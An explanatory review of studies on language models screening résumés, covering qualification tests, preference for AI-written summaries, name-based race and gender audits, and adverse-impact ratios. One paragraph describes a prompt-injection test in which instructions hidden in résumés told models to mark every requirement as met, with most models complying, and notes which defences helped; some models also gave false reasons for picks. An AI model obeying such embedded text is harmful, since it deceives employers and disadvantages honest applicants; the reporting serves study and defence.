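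GPT-4o-mini then did the same task as three groups of 277 simulated recruiters. The first group had only the task instructions. In the second, each simulated recruiter also had the background of a particular recruiter to imitate. The third group had these backgrounds too, but each could see only the parts of the application platform that the recruiter it imitated had used. A fourth group chose at random.

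Abril and colleagues scored recruiters and AI versions on how closely their choices matched a benchmark of typical AI choices. The AI version given only the instructions scored 1.77 standard deviations above the average recruiter. Having the AI imitate a recruiter's background reduced the gap only to 1.53, but also restricting its information reduced it to 0.80. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from what recruiters had looked at, not how they judged it. Recruiters can't give any weight to a credential on a page they never open, even if they would have valued it.

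The recruiters' scores were closer to those of the random group, which scored 0.30 standard deviations lower. The researchers had matched the applicants closely, so there was often little reason to prefer either one, and the result doesn't mean that recruiters usually choose at random. The AI versions also had an advantage because the scale measures agreement with AI. Since the study didn't measure weights, it can't show whether GPT-4o-mini gave more weight to a degree or a year of experience than the recruiters did.

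### A negative weight can still help applicants

When an employer replaces recruiters with a model, the effect on candidates with a given trait depends on both the weight the model gives that trait and the weight the recruiters gave it. Even an exact list of the model's weights therefore wouldn't show who gains. Cowgill states this formally as Proposition 9 of his theory.

Suppose a recruiter deducts 2 points for inexperience and a model deducts 1, but their scores are otherwise identical. Both pass anyone who scores at least 7. There are 100 experienced and 100 inexperienced applicants, and before any deduction each group has 20 people at each score from 5 to 9.

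| | Recruiter | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction for inexperience | 2 points | 1 point |
| Experienced applicants who pass | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Inexperienced applicants who pass | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The model gives inexperience a weight of −1. Inexperienced applicants still pass less often than experienced ones, but switching to the model doubles their chances. If the employer had only 80 places and broke ties at random, the model would pass an average of 30 inexperienced applicants instead of 20, and 50 experienced ones instead of 60.

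Replacing recruiters with a model can leave candidates worse off even if they have a credential that both reward. For example, people with referrals lose if recruiters add 3 points for a referral and the model adds only 1.

Cowgill therefore warns against judging a hiring algorithm by its published weights alone. He reports that the weights and the effects often had opposite signs in his field experiment, where the gains came from unconventional candidates. The paper's section for this evidence contains only a heading, so readers can't tell how often this happened or for which traits, but the arithmetic holds without it.

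The same applies to Gemini's deduction of 2.25 points for inexperience. Using Gemini would help inexperienced developers if Malt's clients penalize inexperience more heavily, and hurt them if the clients are more lenient. Even a model that ignores names can change a group's chances compared with human recruiters. Participants in the experiment by Stephany and colleagues chose women more often than men, whether or not the candidates had AI skills. If an employer replaced people like these with a model that ignored names but otherwise judged the same way, fewer women would get interviews.

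## Do language models respond to qualifications or to wording?

A credential can affect a screening decision only if the screener notices it, and on a real résumé it may take up half a sentence in the middle of a paragraph. A language model could miss it, or rate an applicant higher just for writing well. Researchers can test for both errors without treating recruiters' judgments as correct.

Researchers test this by taking a résumé that meets every requirement of a job and removing one required qualification. A sound screener should choose the complete version, however it weighs the qualifications. The researchers also write two versions with the same qualifications in different words, which a sound screener should rate equally.

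### One qualification apart

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, a Princeton University study, ran this test on nine language models. The researchers collected 186 job descriptions, mostly in technology, and had Claude and Gemini write résumés that met the listed requirements exactly. The same two models then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding one to three preferred qualifications. Each model under test saw two résumés in random order and could pick either one or abstain, in effect calling a tie.

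The table shows how often each model made errors. The first two columns of results are averages across the pairs written by Claude and those written by Gemini. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Didn't pick the better candidate, one qualification apart | Didn't pick the better candidate, three apart | Picked a winner between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 5% |
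| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.5% | 3.0% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.0% | 2.5% | 63% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5% | 23.0% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.5% | 8.5% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.0% | 18.0% | 4% |

The best models almost always chose the stronger candidate when the gap was three qualifications, but even Claude Sonnet 4 failed to do so on one pair in ten when the gap was a single qualification. Most of these failures were abstentions. For the median model, only 7% of errors were choices of the weaker candidate. If the same share applies to Claude's errors on pairs one qualification apart, it chose the weaker candidate in fewer than 1% of those pairs.

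Llama 3.3 70B appears excellent at judging pairs of equally qualified candidates, but only because it called ties so readily. It also abstained on many pairs where one candidate was better. Llama 3.1 8B rarely called a tie. Some models that picked a winner between equal candidates gave false reasons, such as better formatting. The equal pairs also differed in signs of race and gender, such as names, so wording may not explain all of these choices.

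Some of the "errors" are debatable. For a job that asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", seven of eight models abstained when one résumé listed a computer science degree and the other listed no education. Abstaining could be right if the second person's experience was good enough. In another pair, the better résumé added only a phrase about technical curiosity and passion, and six of nine models abstained, as a recruiter might well have done.

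One sample pair in the paper breaks the rule that the stronger résumé must contain everything in the weaker one. The stronger résumé gains a computer science degree and experience with AI tools, but loses a business degree and a line about managing vendors' budgets. The researchers checked a sample of pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors. Even so, the best models' true error rates on these résumés are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

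When the researchers made the same edits to real software engineers' résumés from Reddit, the models picked the better candidate nine percentage points less often on average. Rewording the instructions also affected some models' success rates. Gemma's success rate on software engineering jobs fell from 96% to 69% with one rewording, while GPT-5's stayed at 94%.

### A missing requirement and an unchanged decision

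Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran a similar test on four newer open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each of 14 jobs in India, they wrote 15 versions of a résumé by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Each model assessed all 210 résumés 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

The models gave either a yes-or-no shortlisting decision or a score out of 100. The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs the result fell, on average, after Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications.

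| Model | One removed: shortlisted less often | One removed: lower score | Three removed: shortlisted less often | Three removed: lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 11 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

Nemotron was no less likely to shortlist candidates who lacked one requirement in any of the 14 jobs, and in 12 of them it was no less likely to shortlist candidates who lacked three. The models did usually give lower scores to candidates with missing requirements. For a software engineering job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three requirements were missing. It still shortlisted the candidate every time, so an employer who asked only for a yes or no wouldn't see the drop.

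The scores are less reliable than they look in the table, because any fall counts, however small. A score that fluctuated at random would fall in about half of the jobs, so 11 out of 14 isn't strong evidence. Roy and colleagues estimate that removing the evidence of automated testing raised DeepSeek's score for the same software engineering job by two points.

The order of the résumés also affected the result. All four models chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate's résumé came second. When it came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek chose the stronger candidate less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win, but this doesn't follow, because the models could also call a tie. An employer can detect the problem by running each comparison in both orders.

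Roy and colleagues averaged the 20 repeat runs and don't report how often the same résumé got different verdicts across them.

Fifteen experts compared pairs of résumés that differed by one qualification. About 80% of their judgments matched the intended order, even though the form highlighted the changed text. This isn't directly comparable with the models' results, but it suggests that people wouldn't get a perfect score on such a test either.

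### When a model reads its own writing

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, compared human-written and model-written summaries of the same candidates. They took 2,245 real résumés written before language models became common. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of similar length. They then gave the same model only the original and new summaries, in random order, and asked it to choose the stronger one.

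Eight of the nine models chose their own summaries more often than the human-written ones. Xu and colleagues measure this bias as the percentage of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the percentage that went to the human one. After adjusting statistically for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé, they found a bias of 67 to 82 points in the five larger models. GPT-4o's bias of 82 points means it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one about 9 times.

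Eighteen online workers, not recruiters, compared some of the same summaries without knowing who had written them, with 30 pairs for each comparison. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 70B chose their own summaries even where the workers thought the human one was better. But Xu and colleagues don't report how often the workers preferred human writing overall, so the workers may have preferred most of the AI summaries too.

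The models may also have been responding partly to qualifications. In one example, a human resources clerk's own summary mentions no degree or certificate, while GPT-4o's version adds a bachelor's degree and a professional certification from elsewhere on the résumé. A judge who sees only the summaries has good reason to choose GPT-4o's. The statistical adjustment probably removes only part of this advantage. In a better test of wording, the models were told to polish the human summary without changing the person's experience or qualifications. The preference for AI text weakened but mostly persisted.

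The models' "self-preference" looks more like a general preference for AI writing over human writing. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries over its own, and LLaMA showed little preference for its own summaries over those of either of the other two models. After the adjustment, only DeepSeek clearly favoured its own summaries, by 12 to 16 points.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five people, each with a human-written and an AI-written summary, and the model picked four of the ten summaries. They report that the AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantage in sales and accounting. These figures appear to be differences in percentage points, which would be a larger advantage than a relative increase of the same size. If they refer to shares of the four places, a 60-point gap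 means 3.2 places for AI summaries and 0.8 for human ones.

However, a choice between two descriptions of the same person shows how consistent a preference is, not how strong. A model with only a slight preference for AI prose could choose it nearly every time when nothing else differs, but still pick a better-qualified person who wrote their own summary. The simulation has the same weakness, because every human-written summary competed with an AI-written version of the same summary.

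Xu and colleagues tried two fixes. One was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The other was a majority vote among the original model and two very small ones.

| Model | Original bias | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote cut the bias by more than half for all three models, but the instruction did so only for LLaMA. The vote may reduce bias merely by adding randomness. The smaller of the two extra models chose between its own summaries and human ones almost at random. If both extra models chose at random, they would agree half the time, and their shared choice would then decide the result. That alone would cut GPT-4o's bias from 82 to 41, but it would also make the panel worse at detecting real differences between candidates.

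### A small test of two products

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) reports a test of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Staff at the campaign group signed up for free trials, posted ten identical listings for each of two jobs, and applied repeatedly with the same CVs. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. Both also scored CVs written by ChatGPT higher than the staff's own, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities.

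On Talenteria, the scores for identical CVs differed enough to separate an interview from a rejection, under cut-offs the testers had chosen themselves. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), a score below about 6 out of 10 meant rejection and a score between 6 and 9 meant an interview, so a small change in score could alter the outcome for a candidate near 6.

The test also can't separate the effect of AI writing from that of keyword matching. ChatGPT received the whole job advertisement and the person's work history, while the staff's own CVs were bare lists of jobs and education. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) said that a CV tailored to the advertisement may score higher because it contains more matching terms, whoever wrote it. The company accepted that scores can vary somewhat and said it has since replaced its GPT-4-generation models with GPT-5 ones. All the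 applications were based on only two real people, so the test shows that these problems can occur in products on sale, but not how common they are.

### Do recruiters fall for polish too?

Employers also respond to better writing. *A look at how the use of algorithmic writing assistance for résumés*, a summary from CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, describes an experiment on an online labour market. Applicants who got help from a writing tool were hired 8% more often than those who didn't. The study found no evidence that the help led employers to hire less qualified people.

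This effect is much smaller than the models' preference for AI summaries, but the two can't be compared directly because the employers were choosing between different people and could consider everything else in the applications. To compare them fairly, recruiters would have to judge the same pairs of summaries as the models.

AI rewriting can also change the facts. Personnel Today reports that a recruitment agency had ChatGPT improve 100 real CVs for a job and found an average of 14 embellishments. A ChatGPT-based screening tool scored the new versions higher. Part of that gain may have come from qualifications the applicants didn't have, and those could mislead a recruiter too.

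Recruiters are inconsistent too, and often disagree about the same résumé. But if one model screens every applicant for a job, its bias toward certain wording affects all of them, whereas different recruiters' biases may partly cancel out.

The clearest difference between recruiters and language models is that a model may follow instructions written in a résumé. Roy and colleagues inserted lines into résumés, such as a claim that the manager had already selected the candidate, followed by an instruction to mark every requirement as met. Without protection, three of the four models frequently complied. GPT-OSS stopped complying after a warning that text in a résumé is never an instruction. For MiniMax and DeepSeek, combining a warning with a symbol between all the words of the résumé greatly reduced compliance, but Nemotron continued to follow the inserted instructions. A recruiter who noticed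 such a line would be more likely to reject the applicant.

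## Does a candidate's name change the decision of a recruiter or a model?

A screener whose decision changes with the name alone is responding to something other than qualifications. Economists have long tested employers for this with correspondence studies, which use fictitious applications that differ only in a signalled trait, such as race. In these studies, employers were less likely to reply to applicants with Black names. Researchers have now tried the same test on language models. Most recent models slightly favour applicants with Black names, though the results vary a good deal with the task and the job.

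### How employers responded

The best-known correspondence study is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, they sent 4,870 made-up résumés in response to over 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

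Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name therefore made a callback about 50% more likely, an advantage about as large as eight extra years of experience.

Better credentials also seemed to help white applicants more. The stronger résumés raised the callback rate by 2.3 points for white names and 0.5 points for Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan treat this as one of their main results, but their figures imply that the 1.8-point difference between those gains has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

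In a far larger experiment between 2019 and 2021, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022). Most vacancies received eight applications, in pairs with one Black and one white name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applications with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The main estimate of the gap is 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7 to 2.4.

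Racial and gender gaps varied widely across firms. The 20% of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Women and men were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because firms that favoured men offset those that favoured women. The standard deviation of the gender gap across firms was 2.7 percentage points, larger than the average penalty for a Black name.

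Both experiments test the employer's whole screening process, not recruiters alone, and a callback shows only that an application got through it. In 2001 most of the résumés arrived by fax, so people probably read nearly all of them. By 2019 that was much less certain, because outside providers hosted the application sites of 83 of the 108 firms, and such providers often advertise automated screening.

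Kline and colleagues doubt that the software explains why some firms discriminated more than others. Their tables imply that the choice of software provider accounts for about 10% of the variation in racial gaps between firms. (They write 0.1% in the text, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) But this comparison can't show how much software contributed to the average gap, because if every provider's software disadvantaged Black applicants equally, there would be no differences between providers.

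### The same test on 14 models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted this design for language models. It used 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and four pairs of fictional applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a Black name and the other a white one. Each model saw one applicant at a time and returned a yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. A similar test with men's and women's names used 48,048 pairs.

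The table shows the results for half of the models. The gaps are in percentage points, and a positive number means the model favoured white names or men.

| Model | Release | Share passed in the race test | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
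| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model tested from 2023, was also the only one to favour white names or men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear racial gap. Two of those nine results would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women.

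GPT-3.5's racial gap comes from a small minority of pairs. It gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs, which contribute nothing to the gap. It passed only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If race made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide like coin tosses, with about 698 going each way. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from an even one, where b and c are the two counts:

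χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 510² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 leaves no real doubt that GPT-3.5 favoured the white names.

GPT-OSS-120B had a racial gap of only 0.16 points, which could be chance, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total. It passed only the white applicant in 1,382 of these pairs and only the Black applicant in 1,421. Its answer often changed with the name, but without consistently favoring either race. Some of these changes may reflect particular names or small random variations in how the model runs. Repeating the test with two white names in each pair would show how many have nothing to do with race.

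### Equal gaps on unequal bases

GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points is close to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers, but employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5 passed 91%. Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5's gap is larger, but they give the employers' gap as 1.6 points, which isn't the headline figure in Kline and colleagues' paper.

| | White names passed | Black names passed | Extra callbacks for white names | Extra rejections for Black names |
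|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers, 2001–02 | 9.65% | 6.45% | 50% | 4% |
| Employers, 2019–21 | 25.1% | 23.0% | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 92% | about 90% | 2% | about 27% |

Judged by callbacks, GPT-3.5 discriminated much less than employers did. Judged by rejections, it discriminated much more.

Another comparison counts only the cases where applicants of the two races got different results. GPT-3.5 favoured the white applicant in 68% of the pairs where its results differed. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 157 employers treated the two groups differently, and 71% of them favoured the white applicants. By this measure, GPT-3.5 and the employers of 2001 favoured white applicants about equally often, although the counts aren't exactly alike because most employers had two applicants of each race.

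None of these measures solves the underlying problem, which is that a screener hardly screens if it passes nine in ten applicants. GPT-3.5's gap might be larger or smaller if it had to choose the best tenth. Gao and colleagues could have made the comparison fairer by asking each model to score applicants and then passing the same share for every model. GPT-OSS-120B's pass rate is also uncertain, because it passed 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, though the profiles were built in the same way.

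The models also had little information about the job. Their instructions gave the employer's name, job title, location and posting date, but no job description. A recruiter would find it hard to judge an applicant's fit from that, and might also pass nearly everyone.

### The same model with the opposite preference

Other experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo don't fit the pattern suggested by Gao and colleagues' results, in which an old model reproduced employers' prejudices and newer ones reversed them. An, Huang and colleagues describe one in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They randomly assigned both names and qualifications to about 361,000 made-up résumés and had five models score them from 0 to 100, and GPT-3.5 favoured women.

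The table compares each group with white men with the same qualifications. The last column assumes that an employer passes everyone who scores at least 80, as about 35% of applicants did.

| Group | Difference in GPT-3.5's score | Difference in chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 points | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 points | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 points | −1.4 percentage points |

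Averaged over women and men, Black applicants scored only about 0.07 points lower than white applicants. A study that looked at race alone would have found almost no difference, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men. All five models favoured women, and most also gave Black men lower scores. In Kline and colleagues' experiment with employers, by contrast, the penalty for a Black name was 1.4 points larger for women than for men. Gao and colleagues report race and gender separately, so we can't tell from their results which pattern their models followed.

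Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) also found, in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, that older models favoured women for hiring. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models 120 real résumés under different names. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. But most of the models suggested lower pay for the women, with a gap of under three cents in the dollar across all industries.

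The kind of tool also matters. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which turn each document into a long list of numbers. Tools that use these models rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. White names did significantly better in 85% of the tests and women's names in only 11%. These are percentages of statistical tests, not applicants, so they show how often the models favored a group but not by how much. Training a chatbot to answer hiring questions fairly wouldn't correct an embedding model, which doesn't answer questions.

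Choosing between candidates can also reveal a preference that barely shows in their scores. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and nearly all chose the women more often. But the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* notes that models with this preference treated women and men more equally when they assessed résumés one at a time. As with the AI-written summaries, a model that nearly always picks one side may prefer it only slightly.

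### Opposite gaps in different jobs

*Automating inequality?*, a study published in the journal PNAS in November 2026, suggests that the choice of occupations explains much of the disagreement. Researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for people in 98 occupations, with gender assigned at random, and then tested how models screened them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the average gender gap in screening scores was near zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

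SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, reports a difference of about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. Where fewer than 10% of workers are women, female candidates were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screen. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues there that opposite gaps in different occupations explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. A researcher who tested mostly nurses and one who tested mostly truck drivers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

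The models in this experiment also wrote different résumés for women and men, so it measures more than the effect of a name. Even after the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could identify the intended gender 81% of the time.

Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern when they changed only the name and stated gender on CVs. They created over 14,000 CVs for six types of job in Mexico and had a language model score them. Women's CVs for traditionally masculine jobs, such as truck driver, scored higher when presented as men's, and men's CVs for jobs in nursing or primary teaching scored higher when presented as women's.

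But occupation can't explain all the differences. An and colleagues found that their models favoured women in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. In the freelancer experiment, Gemini gave women lower average scores than men for writing web content, a field where most freelancers are women.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from how the researchers signalled gender. An and colleagues used names, while Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa also stated the person's gender outright, which a model is less likely to overlook. The PNAS study tried both methods and didn't always get the same pattern. When Gerszberg and colleagues used gender-neutral names followed by pronouns such as "she/her", the models' tendency to rate women as more qualified was stronger than with ordinary women's names, so a clearer signal doesn't simply strengthen occupational stereotypes.

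### Overcorrection or an artificial test?

Many researchers suspect that the preference for women and Black candidates comes from post-training. In this stage, developers train a text-predicting model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, including prejudiced ones, and they may have overcorrected for prejudice. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues suggest this as a hypothesis in *Auditing large language models* to explain the slight preference they found for women and non-white candidates.

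Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing models before and after post-training. Demographic effects were small beforehand. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, but it also made the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. Wang and colleagues link the larger penalty to how rarely disability appears in the post-training data. GPT-3.5 had also been post-trained and still favoured white names in the test by Gao and colleagues, so what developers train for evidently matters more than whether they do any post-training.

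Alternatively, the tests themselves may produce the reversal. Gao and colleagues gave the models little information about the job and presented each applicant as a short list of facts with a name chosen to signal race. Models are trained on a lot of text about discrimination, including correspondence studies, and might avoid the answer that looks prejudiced. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that their models overcompensated in this way. If so, a model might behave differently when it processes a long, untidy résumé in an employer's system.

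The preference doesn't seem to fade when the material becomes more realistic, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Gaebler and colleagues used applications for teaching jobs in a large school district, and the preference persisted when they varied the materials and the task. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 real résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave five models instructions in Japanese. Each résumé appeared under 12 men's names and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the preference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

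To test the effect of realism more directly, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details about the company and its culture and told the models to be selective. Gaps in interview rates then reached up to 12% in favour of Black candidates and women, apparently because of the realistic details.

Overcorrection therefore better explains the direction of the bias in recent models, but the size of that bias is much less certain. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research in which minor changes to a prompt reversed the direction of a bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, criticizes earlier studies for testing only one set of conditions and rarely checking that their method could detect bias. A researcher could check this by planting a known bias, for example by telling a model to deduct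 five points from one group's scores, and seeing whether the audit detects it.

### Can an instruction or a missing name remove the effect?

Telling a model to ignore gender has had little success. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to disregard the candidate's name and gender and judge only skills, experience and achievements. The effect of a woman's name on GPT-4o's scores fell only from 0.38 to 0.29 standard deviations, and the effect on Llama 3.3 70B's scores rose from 0.07 to 0.13. In the PNAS study, much of the bias also remained when the models were asked to be neutral. According to Carrasco Farré, asking the models to favour women changed scores by more than 20%, several times the gap the instruction was meant to correct.

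Removing the names worked much better. When Hoffstedde and colleagues used software to replace each name with a placeholder, nearly all of the preference for women disappeared. But the placeholders also unexpectedly caused GPT-4o's safety filter to block 42% of the requests.

The experiment's design partly explains this success. Each résumé was the same for women and men apart from the name, so little else could reveal the candidate's gender. A recruiter or a model may still infer gender from other details in real résumés, such as hobbies, women's colleges, career breaks and wording.

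## What do selection rates at employers show about tools in use?

Experiments that change the name on a made-up résumé isolate the effect of the name, but they don't measure how many women or Black applicants a tool passes at a real employer. Measuring that requires counting who applied and who went forward. Few studies have done this, because the records belong to employers and vendors and often leave out applicants' race and gender.

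### The four-fifths rule

The usual measure in the United States is the adverse-impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If an employer passes 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 30/40, or 0.75. Guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, which is why people call this the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, also looks at whether the difference could be due to chance:

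z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. With 100 applicants in each group, the example above gives a z of about 1.5, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 200 in each group, z is 2.1.

A tool that fails both tests has an "adverse impact", but this doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because the employer can still defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications, and it can look acceptable when nearly everyone passes. If 98% of one group and 80% of another pass, the ratio is 0.82, although the second group is rejected ten times as often.

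The rule's official standing is in doubt because the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Ogletree notes that the EEOC's agenda only describes what it intends to do and doesn't itself change the law.

### How pooling hides a gap

The ratio depends heavily on which applications go into it. Suppose an employer uses a tool for two jobs.

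| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Adverse-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job has a large gap that is unlikely to be chance (z = 2.9), but the pooled figures look perfectly equal.

Pooling jobs can also create a gap between groups that exists in neither job. Suppose a tool passes half of all applicants for one job and a fifth for another, whatever their group. If 80 of 100 people in group A apply for the first job and 20 for the second, and group B does the reverse, 44 people from A pass and 26 from B. The pooled ratio of B's pass rate to A's is 0.59.

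### Pymetrics, position by position

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the vendor's applications and found no group below the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues found the same result when they pooled their own data, which cover 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022. They then tested each position separately, because the US guidelines apply to individual jobs.

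| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

The last column includes a correction for the false alarms that are inevitable across hundreds of tests. Without this correction, the figures for Asian and Black applicants are 8.5% and 17.6%.

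Positions with adverse impact against Black applicants made up about a tenth of those tested but received 26% of all Black applications, or 39,986. If the tool had recommended these applicants at the top group's rate, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. That implies an average gap of 29 percentage points in these positions, compared with 6 points in the pooled data. In positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants, the same calculation gives 29,320 more recommendations out of 115,317 applications, an average gap of 25 points.

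The test finds adverse impact slightly too often, because it compares each group with whichever group happened to do best in that position. But chance can't explain most of the result. The data include almost as many Hispanic applicants as Black ones, and the same test found adverse impact against Hispanic applicants in fewer than 1% of positions.

Missing data are a bigger worry, because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues think they therefore undercounted the affected positions. They are probably right, since small samples rarely produce significant results, but people who report their race may also differ from those who don't.

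Pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model before use. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a limit on adverse impact. A model that passes such a check can still produce a gap in selection rates later if applicants differ from the people in the test data.

### Rejected by every model

An applicant rejected by one recruiter may be accepted by another. Bommasani and colleagues examined whether this still holds when one vendor supplies the models for many employers. Among people who applied to four positions screened with pymetrics models, 10% were recommended for none, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

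If every model independently rejected half of its applicants, about 6% of people who applied four times would be rejected every time, as would only 0.1% of those who applied ten times. The researchers' baseline instead uses each position's actual rejection rate. At every number of applications, more people were rejected every time than this baseline predicted.

Some of this results from the system's design. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone many times. It also used 42 of its models at more than one employer, and an applicant scored twice by the same model got the same score.

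But good screeners would also agree with one another about weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability, so they can't tell how much of the repeated rejection was deserved. They contrast their result with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, where repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce. Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in quality, so employers would tend to reject the same people even if they shared no software.

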